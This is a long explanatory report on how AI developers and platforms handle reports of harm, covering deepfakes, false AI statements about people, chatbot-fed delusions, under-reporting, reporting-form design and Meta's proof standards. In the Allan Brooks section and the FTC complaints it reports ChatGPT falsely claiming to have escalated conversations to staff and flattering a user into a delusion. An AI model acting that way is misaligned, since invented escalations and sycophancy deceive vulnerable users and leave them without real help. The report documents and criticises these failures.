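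Sora produced videos with the actor Bryan Cranston's face and voice without his consent. He raised this with his union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October, he, OpenAI, the union and leading talent agencies issued a joint statement in which OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards. The date of his first complaint is not public, but it was at most three weeks earlier.

The two remedies helped different people. The pause protected King, and OpenAI let other estates request the same, which mainly helps families that have someone to make the request. The change after Cranston's complaint was meant to protect anyone who had not agreed to appear, so a famous actor's complaint also helped unknown people whose faces Sora might have copied.

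Events at xAI give less support to the idea that famous victims come first. In August 2025 a journalist at The Verge reported that xAI's Grok had made topless videos of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. In late December X users began asking Grok on a large scale to undress women in photographs. Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, told Reuters that users had done this to a picture she posted on New Year's Eve. When she protested, other users made more such images.

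Ashley St. Clair, a writer with a large following and the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, fared little better. According to the lawsuit she filed in January 2026, X first told her that the images of her did not break its rules. It then promised to prevent more of them, but they kept appearing. Her connection to Musk, who owned both X and xAI, apparently did not guarantee her a quick response.

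xAI restricted image requests to Grok on X to paying users on 9 January 2026 and announced its broader block on revealing edits of real people on 14 January. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain and California were investigating. The company had at first emphasised that users who made illegal images would face consequences. It has not published how long it took to handle women's reports, so Yukari and St. Clair can illustrate what happened but cannot show whether unknown women generally waited longer.

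The table gives the earliest warning with a public date, which may not be the first the company received.

| Case | Earliest dated warning | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Blackburn | Her letter, 31 October 2025 | Google announced Gemma's removal from AI Studio | Same day |
| Gemma, Starbuck | His lawsuit, 22 October 2025 | The same removal | 9 days |
| AI Overviews, Wolf River | Its lawsuit, March 2025 | False claim still appearing in November 2025 | 8 months, unresolved |
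| AI Overviews, Keene | His lawsuit, by 22 September 2025 | False claims until late September 2026, he alleges | A year, unresolved |
| Designer, Swift | Jones's report, December 2023 | Microsoft tightened the tool in late January 2024 | About 8 weeks |
| Sora 2, King | Bernice King's request, early October 2025 | OpenAI paused videos of him on 16 October | Under 2 weeks |
| Grok, real people | Report on Swift videos, August 2025 | xAI announced a block on X on 14 January 2026 | 5 months |

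### Slow help for the famous and quick help for the unknown

Starbuck, Keene and St. Clair all had an audience, and all say that they warned a company and the harm continued. A fourth example is Dave Fanning, a popular Irish broadcaster. Microsoft's MSN website showed his photograph with an AI-written article about a sexual misconduct trial, although nobody had charged him with such an offence. The article was only briefly visible, according to The Star, but the lawsuit he filed in early 2024 was still pending in late 2025.

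The best example of quick help to people without a public profile is OpenAI's withdrawal of the overly flattering GPT-4o update. The company released it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April, after users had posted examples of the chatbot praising bad ideas. The withdrawal protected everyone who used the model. Although the victims were not prominent, the case was salient because thousands of people were discussing the fault in public. Some of OpenAI's own testers had said before the release that the model seemed slightly off, but, as with Jones, the company acted only after a public reaction.

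Cases in which an unknown individual reported a harm privately and got a quick solution are much harder to find. Allan Brooks, a Canadian whose conversations with ChatGPT had fed a delusion, is a well-known example of someone who did not get one. But the shortage of successful cases is weak evidence of neglect, because people whose problems a company solves quickly have little reason to call a newspaper.

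### Two studies of responses to AI harm

Two research teams have looked for patterns across hundreds of incidents. Richards, Benn and Zilka studied the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports, in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). They downloaded the database in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, and classified the incidents by who built the system, who used it and who was harmed. Then they read 638 reports on the 48 incidents for which the database's editors had recorded a response.

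The editors had labelled 163 reports as responses, but Richards and colleagues counted only five that met the database's own definition, an official public response from an organisation or person allegedly responsible. Some of the other 97% contained a comment a journalist had obtained from the company, often blaming the user or a supplier. Others described what parents, campaigners or lawmakers had done. Richards and colleagues give the total as 163 in one place and 64 in another, but only 163 fits their 97%.

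Richards and colleagues found that organisations tended to receive more substantial responses than individual users. Microsoft published a blog post when its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages in 2016, but it opened a formal investigation within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation. Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and it is thin. They found responses to only seven incidents in which users were harmed and one company had both built and run the system. In three of those, legal or regulatory pressure had forced the company to engage. The two Microsoft cases also involved different products and different kinds of harm, so the victim's status may not explain the difference.

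The finding concerns organisations and users, though people sometimes stretch it into a claim about celebrities. The study has a category for prominent victims, defined as people harmed because the public knows them, but it does not show that companies responded to them more often or sooner.

Some of its evidence points the other way. Incidents in which nobody could identify the developer or the user of the system made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with responses. One of them concerned fake nude images of girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey. The girls were not well known, but their parents organised, the police investigated, and state and federal politicians took up the issue. None of this response came from an AI developer, and the police struggled because they had not recovered any of the images.

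The second team, Xiao, Zou and colleagues, used the AIAAIC repository, which is also built mostly from public sources such as news articles. For *What Comes After Harm?*, they analysed all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024. They read 200 cases in which something tangible had followed the harm, such as a refund or a redesign, and identified ten kinds of response. They then used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to look for these responses in the whole collection.

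In 51% of the incidents, all of which had become public, the company or person responsible made a statement, such as an apology, a justification or a denial. Only 25% involved any remedy, such as a fine, the removal of content or a payment to victims. Compensation was paid in 6%, the AI's design was changed in 11%, and a product or feature was permanently ended in 4%. AI companies were more than four times as likely to make a statement as to change a design, issue a recall or pay compensation.

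The smaller percentages may be unreliable. Xiao and colleagues checked the model against human readers on 200 incidents, and it identified responses correctly 87% of the time. An error rate of 13% could badly distort a figure as low as 6%, depending on whether the model tended to miss compensation or wrongly detect it. The researchers also separate affected users from affected non-users but not famous people from unknown ones, so their results are better evidence of how little companies usually do than of whom they do it for.

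Both collections miss most harm that never reached the press. Richards and colleagues add that the AI Incident Database relies almost entirely on reports in English and that a few people submitted hundreds of them. The number of reports on an incident partly depends on how long one volunteer kept searching, so it is a poor measure of public attention.

### Possible reasons for quick action

Ease of repair fits more of these cases than prominence does. Google could remove Gemma from one website, OpenAI could restore an earlier version of GPT-4o, and blocking videos of King required only a rule about one recognisable man. Correcting a false claim about Wolf River in every possible search answer is much harder. Even if Google had wanted to help Wolf River as much as it wanted to help Blackburn, the correction might have taken longer.

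But developers don't always make easy fixes promptly. xAI could have switched off Grok's image editing on any day in early January, but it first restricted the feature to paying customers. Gemma is an even better test, because removing it from AI Studio would have been as easy on 22 October as on 31 October. The harm was also similar, since the model's output had falsely accused both complainants of sexual crimes. In those nine days, however, a senator had become involved and the complaints had multiplied. This makes Gemma the strongest case that prominence influences who is helped first, though a large company may also have needed nine days to review a lawsuit.

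The severity of a harm explains little about how quickly AI developers act on it. OpenAI acted on disrespectful videos of a man who died in 1968 faster than xAI acted on sexual images of living women. This shows that a serious harm can wait longer than a milder one when no common rule governs how quickly companies must act. It does not show that either company ranked the two harms in that order, because the comparison is between different companies.

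Lawsuits have had mixed results. Meta settled with Starbuck in August 2025, four months after he sued over false statements by its AI, and took him on as an adviser. Nina Brown, a professor of media law quoted by The Star, expects companies to settle whenever a claim looks dangerous to them. Wolf River and Keene sued Google but say the false statements continued. American law should favour unknown people, because a private person has to prove only negligence, while a public figure must show that the company knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. But this advantage is of little use to someone who can't afford to sue, and Xiao and colleagues found that legal action was slow and more accessible to people and organisations with money.

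The effect of press coverage is difficult to separate from that of prominence because famous people attract so much coverage. Coverage can lead to changes even when no famous person is involved. Google removed some AI-written health summaries in January 2026 after the Guardian reported errors in them. But coverage doesn't always work, and Grok made headlines for about two weeks before xAI announced its broader block. Governments were threatening or imposing penalties by then, so it is impossible to say how much the headlines achieved by themselves.

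Fame seems to matter less than the ability to cause trouble for a company that doesn't act. Keene is well known but has no authority over Google, whereas Blackburn could question its representative in the Senate. Cranston had the support of a union and talent agencies whose members OpenAI might want in its videos, and Indonesia could cut xAI off from a country of more than 280 million people. Meta's cross-check tags also reflected how much trouble a mistake could cause the company. A desire to avoid such trouble would explain why Blackburn got a quick response and several other well-known people did not. This remains a hypothesis, since none of these companies has published the internal discussions behind its decision.

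### Why the cases cannot give a rate

Keene's case, if his account is accurate, shows that well-known people don't always get quick help, and the GPT-4o withdrawal shows that companies don't act only for them. If a case shows that a company was able to act within a day, a delay of months over an equally simple repair is harder to defend. But counting the cases in the table would not show how much more likely a famous person is to get quick help.

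An invented example shows how far off such a count could be. Suppose a developer receives equally serious reports from 1,000 unknown people and 20 famous ones, and within a week solves the problem for 900 of the unknown people and 10 of the famous ones. The press covers all 20 famous cases because of who the victims are. It covers only five of the others, all from people the developer hadn't helped, since those who got help had no reason to go public. A researcher working from news reports would find that the developer quickly helped half of the famous victims and none of the unknown ones, when it had actually helped 90% of the unknown ones that quickly.

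News coverage can also err in the opposite direction, by understating famous people's advantage. If an actor's agent can solve a problem with one phone call, nobody writes an article about it, and the public hears only about the famous people for whom the call did not work. Working out which error is larger would require the developer's own records of every report, including those it resolved quietly and those it never answered.

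## Receiving reports: who gets through to the developer

Even a developer's complete records would omit people who tried to report a harm and failed, and people who never tried. This gap is called *under-reporting*. If it is more common among people without money or connections, they are at a disadvantage before anyone ranks the reports, and no rule for ordering reports can help people whose reports never arrive.

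### Allan Brooks's attempts to reach OpenAI

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a small-business owner in Ontario, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Over about three weeks and 300 hours of conversation, the chatbot convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger, according to Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*. He had no history of mental illness. The delusion ended after he described his discoveries to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were true close to zero. Brooks has since sued OpenAI, alleging in Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* that he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times and that it reassured him each time.

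Brooks then told ChatGPT to report itself. It answered that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI", and said in another exchange that staff would review the session manually. It had not escalated anything. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later read the whole conversation and found these claims so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether ChatGPT had gained this ability since he left. The company confirmed that it had not. In his analysis, which Landymore describes in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, Adler also explained that ChatGPT could not see whether OpenAI's automatic systems had flagged the conversation.

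A false confirmation like this can do more damage than a missing report button, because someone who thinks staff are already reading the case has little reason to look for another way to reach them. Brooks still emailed OpenAI's support address, offering full transcripts and warning that others might not be as lucky. He alleges that it took several emails to get an answer from a person, who eventually wrote that his experience showed "a critical failure in the safeguards". Adler found the replies largely generic or misdirected. Support staff gave advice about personalisation settings, such as how to change what ChatGPT called him, and did not escalate the case to the company's Trust & Safety team. Both accounts can be true, since an employee may recognise a serious failure and still not pass it to anyone who can act on it.

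OpenAI could also have noticed the problem without any message from Brooks. OpenAI and MIT had developed classifiers, programs that label text automatically, to detect this sort of behaviour in chatbots. Adler ran them on one of Brooks's conversations, which contained more than 200 messages from ChatGPT. They labelled 83% of the messages as over-validating Brooks, 86% as showing unwavering agreement and 91% as affirming that he was unique. The percentages varied between conversations. Without figures for ordinary chats, it's unclear whether an automatic alert would have singled out Brooks among millions of users.

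An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress, for example by directing them to professional help and encouraging breaks in long sessions. OpenAI also began sending sensitive conversations to a different model and set up a mental health council, according to *AI craziness mitigation efforts*. These changes concern what the chatbot does and may prevent some harm, but the spokesperson did not mention any change in how support staff recognise and pass on reports like Brooks's. Futurism reported that Adler had advised OpenAI to staff support with people trained to handle traumatic experiences.

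OpenAI had begun to withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update before Brooks asked about pi, but his lawyers say this did not protect him. A general fix can miss some people, and the company then depends on their reports to learn this.

Brooks had advantages that many people in his position lack. He had kept a full record of the conversation, could describe the problem in English and was willing to tell the New York Times about it under his own name. He also helped start the Human Line, a support group with about 200 members, including friends and relatives of people who had been through similar crises (Michigan Public, 2026). As with the CCDH's test of OpenAI's reporting form, there is no famous person's report to compare with his.

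### Complaints to a regulator

Some people who can't reach a company complain to a regulator instead. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gave the magazine WIRED 200 complaints that mentioned ChatGPT. Most were routine, such as complaints about subscriptions that customers couldn't cancel. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports that seven alleged a chatbot had caused or worsened delusions or paranoia. At that ratio, a support worker would read about 28 other complaints for each one about delusions or paranoia, which may partly explain why Brooks received generic advice.

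Gizmodo's *'This Was Trauma by Simulation'* prints the text of several complaints from a batch of 93. A mother in Utah told the FTC in March 2025 that ChatGPT was advising her delusional son not to take his medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She had not contacted OpenAI because she couldn't find a phone number. A user in Pennsylvania with dangerously high blood pressure wrote that in April ChatGPT had claimed to be contacting human support every hour and said it was safe to rest because help was coming. If that is accurate, ChatGPT was inventing escalations a month before it did so with Brooks.

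FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* covers about 200 complaints against several AI companies, a different set from WIRED's. In the documents FedScoop obtained, a paying customer in Taiwan alleges that instructions from ChatGPT wiped storage drives holding evidence for a lawsuit, and that customer service provided no human help. Another customer, who had deleted an account by mistake, says OpenAI helps business customers recover their data but refuses individuals. If true, this is unequal access based on contract size, and an audit limited to famous names would miss it.

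The FTC removed the complainants' names, so Gizmodo could not check their stories. The complaints also come from people who knew the agency existed and thought it worth writing to. They show that some people failed to reach OpenAI, but not what share did.

### Legal knowledge and paid help

Some victims reach a company but use a form that gets no result. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested two of the forms on the social network X in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024). They used AI to generate nude pictures of five fictional women and posted each picture ten times, spread across ten new accounts. Posing as the women, they reported 25 posts as copyright infringement and the other 25 as non-consensual nudity.

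X removed every picture in the copyright group within 25 hours, taking about 20 hours on average. It removed none in the nudity group during the three weeks of the study. It also temporarily suspended the five accounts accused of copyright infringement and took no action against the other five. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) gives the same figures.

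X took down all the reported copies of one woman's picture within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals were not independent decisions. The copyright reports also contained more legal detail, which X had demanded when the researchers tried a shorter message. The posts had only about eight views each, so X might have handled a widely shared picture differently. But these limitations don't come close to explaining a difference between 100% and zero. The most likely explanation is that US law required platforms to act promptly on copyright notices and did not yet require them to remove intimate images. Since 19 May 2026 the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required removal within 48 hours of a valid report, so the results describe how X handled reports under the old law.

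The study shows how legal advice can decide whether a report succeeds, though it did not compare famous victims with unknown ones, and all five fictional women were young and white. A lawyer would have known to try the copyright form, but it only works for someone who owns the picture, usually because she took it herself. The form also requires a home address, which X passes on to whoever posted the picture. A woman hiding from a violent former partner who posted her picture would have to choose between leaving it online and telling him where she lives.

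People with money can also pay someone to search for deepfakes of them. The media personality Paris Hilton has found more than 105,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of herself with help from the company Loti, and more than 74,000 of them have come down, according to her article *Taking down my deepfakes isn't enough* (2026). Hilton is Loti's chief advocacy officer and was promoting its new consumer app, so the article is partly an advertisement. It does not give the service's price or show how quickly websites responded to her.

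In tests before their main study, Li and colleagues found that reporting one copy of a picture on X did not get the others removed, so the number of images still matters. Reporting 105,000 images separately, at five minutes each, would take 8,750 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. The nurse probably has far fewer copies of her fake picture to report, but she has to find them alone, look at each one and describe it to a stranger. About 31,000 of Hilton's images remain, which suggests that even well-organised help has limits.

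### Six filters before an incident is recorded

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that an incident must pass to appear in a public database. The right-hand column gives examples of who may drop out at each.

| Filter | What has to happen | Who may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can notice the harm | A woman who can't pay for a search and doesn't know that a fake image of her is circulating |
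| Attribution | Someone recognises an AI failure | A loan applicant who never learns that software scored her |
| Recording | Someone makes a record and it survives | A victim who saw the image only on a colleague's phone and has no proof |
| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it | A person who can't use an English form or afford a lawyer |
| Capture | A database picks up the report | A victim with no press contacts, or with coverage only in a local language |
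| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | People harmed gradually, with no single event to describe |

The first four filters also apply to reports sent to a developer. Capture and scope have counterparts inside a company, where a message can go to the wrong inbox or fit none of the categories on a form.

Small disadvantages multiply across successive filters. If one victim has an 80% chance of passing each of six filters and another has a 50% chance, the first victim's case ends up on record 26% of the time and the second's 1.6% of the time. These figures are hypothetical, but they show how a moderate disadvantage at every step can produce a 17-fold gap without anyone deciding to favour either person.

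Victims who get press coverage may be counted more than once. The OECD's incident monitor groups news articles within a four-day window, so a follow-up story a week later may count as a separate incident. At the AI Incident Database, 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, and most of them send in articles they happen to read.

The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of the number of people affected. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users each week showed signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence on the chatbot. The AI Incident Database covers all of them in one entry, *Incident 1253*, which has four reports, while it has eight reports about the death of one 16-year-old boy. OpenAI's estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused these crises, since many of the users may already have been ill. Santa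 Clara University's *About chatbot psychosis* also notes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish findings that reflect well on them.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure the gap for self-harm. They estimated that in 2025 chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 4 million conversations with US users. After removing duplicates and general stories, they found only three individual cases from that year in the OECD's monitor. The two numbers are not directly comparable because most bad answers don't lead to an injury that a newspaper would cover. The 4 million is also probably too high because the researchers applied OpenAI's error rates for especially challenging conversations to ordinary ones and to other companies' chatbots. But even 1% of that estimate would be 40,000 conversations.

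### Estimating how much harm goes unreported

A developer that receives few reports from one group can't tell whether that group suffers little harm or rarely reports it. City governments have the same problem with reports of potholes and fallen trees. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) used repeat reports of the same incident to separate the two explanations.

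The first report proves that the problem exists. From then on, analysts can count how many more reports arrive until the city inspects or fixes it. They add up these repeats for all similar problems and divide by the total time they were watching:

reporting rate = repeat reports after the first ÷ days of observation after the first report

The average delay between the start of a problem and its first report is one divided by this rate. Analysts have to leave out the first report when estimating the rate because they only know about problems that somebody reported. Including it would give every problem at least one report and make people seem quicker to report than they are.

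Suppose a developer tracks fake images circulating in public. It watches 20 images of well-known people for five days each after the first report, a total of 100 incident-days, and receives 30 repeat reports. That is 0.3 reports per image per day, so the first report probably came about 3.3 days after the image appeared, on average. For images of unknown people, it receives 10 repeat reports in 100 incident-days, which implies a rate of 0.1 and an average delay of 10 days.

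The same model gives the share of images that nobody reports. If every image stays up for a week, the chance of no report is e^(−0.3 × 7), or 12%, for the well-known people and e^(−0.1 × 7), or 50%, for the unknown ones. The developer would never hear about half of the unknown victims' images, even if it treated all reports identically.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to more than 220,000 requests about street trees in New York. They estimated that residents took an average of 2.2 days to report a certain type of hazardous tree in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Reporting was faster in neighbourhoods that were denser, richer and whiter and had more college graduates. For the most dangerous problems, the city had on average finished the work in Manhattan before anyone reported a similar problem in another borough. The results for Chicago were largely consistent, although some demographic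 patterns differed.

The calculation assumes that reports of a problem arrive independently and at a steady average rate. It also assumes that staff can recognise which reports concern the same problem and discard repeats from the same person. When staff stop counting may depend on the reports already received, but not otherwise on the reporting rate. If they always stopped just before the second report, for instance, they would find no repeats anywhere. Real data also don't fit the formula exactly. In New York, Liu and colleagues had to add a separate term for the many problems that drew no repeat reports.

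A private chat violates the most important assumption, because usually only one person sees it. If that person reports the harm once, there are no repeat reports, so the formula gives a reporting rate of zero and an infinite delay. Liu and colleagues caution that their method does not easily handle private problems such as bed bugs in a flat, where the few people who know about them are likely to talk to each other. The method suits public AI harms better, such as false search summaries and widely shared fake images. But a news story can prompt thousands of people to report the same image, and analysts would mistake the effect of the publicity for a high reporting rate. They should stop counting reports when the coverage begins or analyse those cases separately.

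Developers need other evidence of harm in private conversations, such as anonymous surveys of users or human review of a random sample of chats. But people in a crisis may not answer surveys, and reviewing chats that nobody has reported intrudes on users' privacy.

### Designing the way in

Requiring an account excludes many of the people AI harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children and notes that the harmed child is often not the user. In Almendralejo, Spain, for example, students used an app to make fake nude images of girls at their school who had never used it. An open web form would let such victims report directly, but would also attract spam and organised campaigns. To manage these, the developer can confirm email addresses, limit how many reports each sender can submit and group identical messages.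 If 10,000 people send the same text, staff should read it once and record the number separately, since it may reflect a widespread harm or only a well-organised campaign.

The form should be short. Sidhu and colleagues recommend asking at first only for what a reporter can reasonably provide and letting people mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. Technical details can come later. Staff will spend more time on follow-up questions, but the nurse will be able to submit a report without knowing which model made the picture. The developer can decide separately what proof she must eventually give. It should also keep her name and address from the person she accuses, which X's copyright form does not do.

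Friends and relatives may notice a crisis when the user does not. Brooks still believed in his discovery when he told ChatGPT that his brother thought he was experiencing some sort of mania. A form for relatives would have given the brother, or the mother in Utah, a way to report their concerns. But an abusive former partner could use the same form to harass someone or find out what she has been writing. The developer should therefore not reveal anything about the user's chats to the reporter, confirm that the user has an account, or suspend the account because of the report alone. This will frustrate relatives, because they may never learn whether their warning had any effect.

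Machine translation has made it much cheaper to accept reports in many languages. The remaining cost is mostly for people who can catch what a translation misses, such as slang, a veiled threat or a harmless-sounding word for suicide. A developer could translate every report automatically and pay native speakers to check those that may involve serious harm. It would also have to translate its replies so that the people who report harms can understand them.

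A case number helps the sender follow up and lets staff link later messages to the original report. With one, the CCDH would have known which of its 20 reports OpenAI had answered. The number should come with an automatic record of when the report arrived, and the sender should be able to look it up on the developer's website. Otherwise a chatbot could invent a case number, just as one invented an escalation for Brooks. With case numbers, more people will ask about progress, and lawyers will have a record they can use against the company. Some executives will see that as a drawback, but it also gives staff a reason to take the report seriously.

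Developers should also stop their chatbots from claiming to have contacted staff. A chatbot could instead give the user a link to the developer's reporting form or, with permission, submit the conversation itself. Direct submission would be easier for someone in distress, but it could also produce many reports from people who are merely annoyed with an answer. Providing a link takes less work and is a reasonable minimum.

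Serious cases need a route to a trained person, which is likely to be the most expensive part of receiving reports. Suppose a developer receives 10,000 reports a day, of which 100 involve serious harm. Its software recognises 90% of the serious reports but also wrongly selects 5% of the others. Staff would receive 585 reports a day, only 90 of them serious, and the software would miss ten. At 15 minutes each, the reports would take about 146 hours a day, or 21 people working seven hours each. Some customers with billing problems would also learn to tick the box for self-harm to reach a person, though better billing support would make this less tempting. The developer should also check a sample of the rejected reports for serious cases the software missed.

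Messages to executives should enter the same queue as everyone else's. An executive who hears from a senator, an investor or an old friend can forward the message to the intake team, which gives it a case number and assesses it by the same rules. Letters from lawyers and questions from journalists may need a separate reply, but the harm they describe should still go in the shared queue. This will sometimes delay an urgent warning, so the intake team needs someone on call who can act at any hour. Executives will also dislike the rule because it stops them from doing favours. The developer can enforce it by recording how each report arrived and hiding that information from the staff who rank it. Audits will still have to check whether well-connected people get better treatment later on.

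## Checking reports: what counts as proof of harm

Once a report is in the shared queue, staff have to decide whether to believe it. A company can ask everyone for the same proof and still favour prominent people if some of the proof it accepts is available only to them. Suppose a developer acts on any report that a newspaper has confirmed. A newspaper may well look into an actor's complaint about a fake picture, but it will probably never hear about the nurse's.

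Companies often need evidence beyond the image itself to tell whether a sexual image of an adult was shared without consent. They can ban every sexual image of a child, but Li and colleagues point out that non-consensual images of adults circulate alongside ones that the people in them chose to share. Two decisions by Meta's Oversight Board describe what evidence Meta accepted and who could provide it.

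### Two public figures and the press

In July 2024 the Oversight Board ruled on two AI-made nude images, one resembling a public figure from India and the other a public figure from the United States. The Indian woman's image appeared on an Instagram account that shared only AI-made or manipulated images of Indian women, according to the Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024). A user reported it as pornography. Nobody at Meta reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's software closed it. The user appealed, and the software closed the appeal too. Meta removed the image only after the Board took the case.

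Meta told the Board that, except for reports about child sexual abuse, its software could close any report without human review if it did not detect a high likelihood of a violation. A report could therefore be closed because the software had missed the problem and the reviewers were busy, before anyone had judged the evidence.

The American woman's picture was already in a *matching bank*, a store of digital fingerprints of banned images that Meta uses to remove copies automatically. Another user had posted it earlier, and Meta's specialists had decided that it broke the rules. When someone posted it again in a Facebook group for AI creations, Meta's software took it down.

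The Board asked why the Indian woman's picture was not in the bank too. Meta answered that media reports had shown the American woman's picture was circulating, and that there had been no such reports about the Indian woman's. Meta added the Indian woman's picture to the bank only after the Board asked.

Both women were public figures, so the difference was press coverage rather than fame itself. The comparison is imperfect because the American woman's picture also broke a second rule by showing someone groping her, and it may have been spreading more widely. But once Meta's staff looked at the pictures, they decided that both broke the same ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop". Media reports had helped determine whether Meta would search for copies. The Board noted that victims without a public profile must either put up with the copies or find and report every one.

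### How a matching bank works

Meta's software converts a banned image into a string of data called a hash and compares it with the hashes of new uploads or pictures already on the site. Depending on how staff have set up the bank of hashes, the software can delete a match or cover it with a warning screen. A single decision can therefore protect a woman from copies she will never have to see. But Li and colleagues warn that an edited copy can easily get past the software. A new AI picture of the same woman also has a different hash.

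One mistake in a bank can also cause many wrongful removals. In the case behind the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a reviewer had wrongly added a cartoon to a bank meant for content linked to criminal organisations. The cartoon showed police officers beating someone. Meta's software then removed copies across Facebook, including one that a user had posted 16 months earlier. Of the 215 people who appealed, 210 won. Their successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took the case about a month later. Meta told the Board that two reviewers had to agree before an image could enter this kind of bank, so that safeguard had failed too. Meta later began testing a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find patterns in such errors, according to its *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*.

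Meta therefore had good reason to want strong evidence before it banked a picture, but press coverage was a poor choice. At most, coverage showed that the picture was spreading. Meta could have checked that by searching its own services for copies, which would have worked equally well for a woman unknown to the press.

### A video of a woman who was not a public figure

In September 2025 an Instagram user posted an eight-second video of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. The next day, Meta's software flagged the video because it might harm a person and was likely to spread. A few days later two users reported it as pornography, and one of them appealed when it stayed up. None of this led to a human review, according to the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, published on 23 June 2026. The user who appealed then told the Board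 that the video was made with AI and impersonated a friend without her consent. The friend had already closed her account.

After the Board raised the case, Meta's specialists left the video up but restricted it to adults. Meta said it had no indication that the woman was "a real person", because she had not reported the video. A report from her would, according to Meta, have meant that the video broke its rules, although it would not have changed the video or the harm to her.

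Meta treated the lack of a report from her as evidence that she might not exist. That is weak evidence if the person has left Instagram or doesn't know the video is there. But Meta's staff may have had less information than the Board. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* states that the video was "explicitly reported" as an AI impersonation. According to the Board, though, both reports to Meta were for pornography, and the friend's explanation came in the appeal to the Board. A reviewer who opened the two reports might have seen only a woman in a dress and a complaint about nudity.

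Meta needed proof because of the rule that applied to the video. Its nudity rule and its ban on sexualised photo manipulation don't require any sign that the person objected, but Meta decided that the woman was too fully covered for it to remove the video under either. The video did fit its rule against non-consensual intimate imagery, which uses a broader definition of "near nudity" that includes someone wearing lingerie in a private setting, but that rule requires evidence of non-consent.

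### Who can supply each kind of proof

Meta told the Oversight Board that it accepts the same signals of non-consent for public figures and for everyone else, but some people can obtain these signals more easily than others.

| Signal Meta accepts | What has to happen | Who can usually supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Vengeful or sensational wording | The person posting reveals a motive in the caption, comments or page title | The abuser |
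| Media report | A news outlet confirms that the image leaked | Mostly public figures |
| Police record | The police take up the complaint | People whom the police believe and help |
| Report from a trusted partner or a survivors' representative | An organisation that Meta recognises takes the case | People who know of such an organisation and can reach it |
| Report from the person shown, or from someone with the same name | She finds the image and reports it | Anyone who knows about the image and can use the form |

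The first signal depends on how careless the abuser is. Meta has its proof if the nurse's former partner writes "this is what she deserves" under the picture, but she has to find other proof if he writes nothing.

Going to the police can be unpleasant as well as slow. Breakthrough Trust, an Indian charity, told the Oversight Board in a comment on the 2024 cases that police and courts in India often ask women why they put pictures of themselves online, even when the reported images are fake. The actor's lawyer can handle much of this for her, but the nurse would have to answer those questions herself.

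Partner organisations could in principle give unknown people the standing that press coverage gives celebrities. The Board doubted that they could do so for many first-time victims, given how many AI images there are. Interviews in *There is literally zero funding* (2026) with "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports platforms must prioritise under EU law, support that doubt. One flagger had a very high success rate, but mainly because copyright violations are fairly clear-cut. Another reported content as illegal, and the platform replied that the content did not break its own terms. These few people work in a separate scheme from Meta's, so their experiences do not show how often Meta's partners succeed. Meta does rely on its partners elsewhere. According to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will examine deepfake video of a UK politician*, Meta said that a fake video of a Scottish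 councillor did not meet its misinformation criteria partly because no "Trusted Partner" had reported it.

That leaves a report from the person shown, which the Board considered the only effective route for people who are not public figures. Such a report supplies the proof, but someone still has to read it. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* records that the councillor reported the video, in which she appeared to make an inflammatory remark about refugees, and then appealed, but no human reviewed the report or the appeal. Being a politician counted against her, because Meta's bullying rules protect public figures less than private people. The Board ordered the video's removal in September 2026 because it was hate speech against refugees, not because of the harm to her. A local politician can therefore be prominent enough to lose protection but lack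 the staff or press contacts to make up for it.

The same failure occurred in a case the Oversight Board decided that day, about a manipulated interview with a young Muslim health campaigner. According to its *Public Comments Portal*, Meta never prioritised another user's report or appeal for human review. The Board mostly hears about decisions that somebody thinks went wrong, so these cases don't show how often Meta leaves such reports unreviewed.

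### The Board's remedies and Meta's objections

In 2024 the Board had already asked Meta to treat signs that a sexual image was made or altered with AI as evidence of non-consent. Meta expanded its definition of intimate imagery in October 2025 to include AI images, but did not add signs of AI use as evidence of non-consent. The human rights group WITNESS, which had advised the Board on both cases, called Meta's answers to the most important recommendations "documented refusals".

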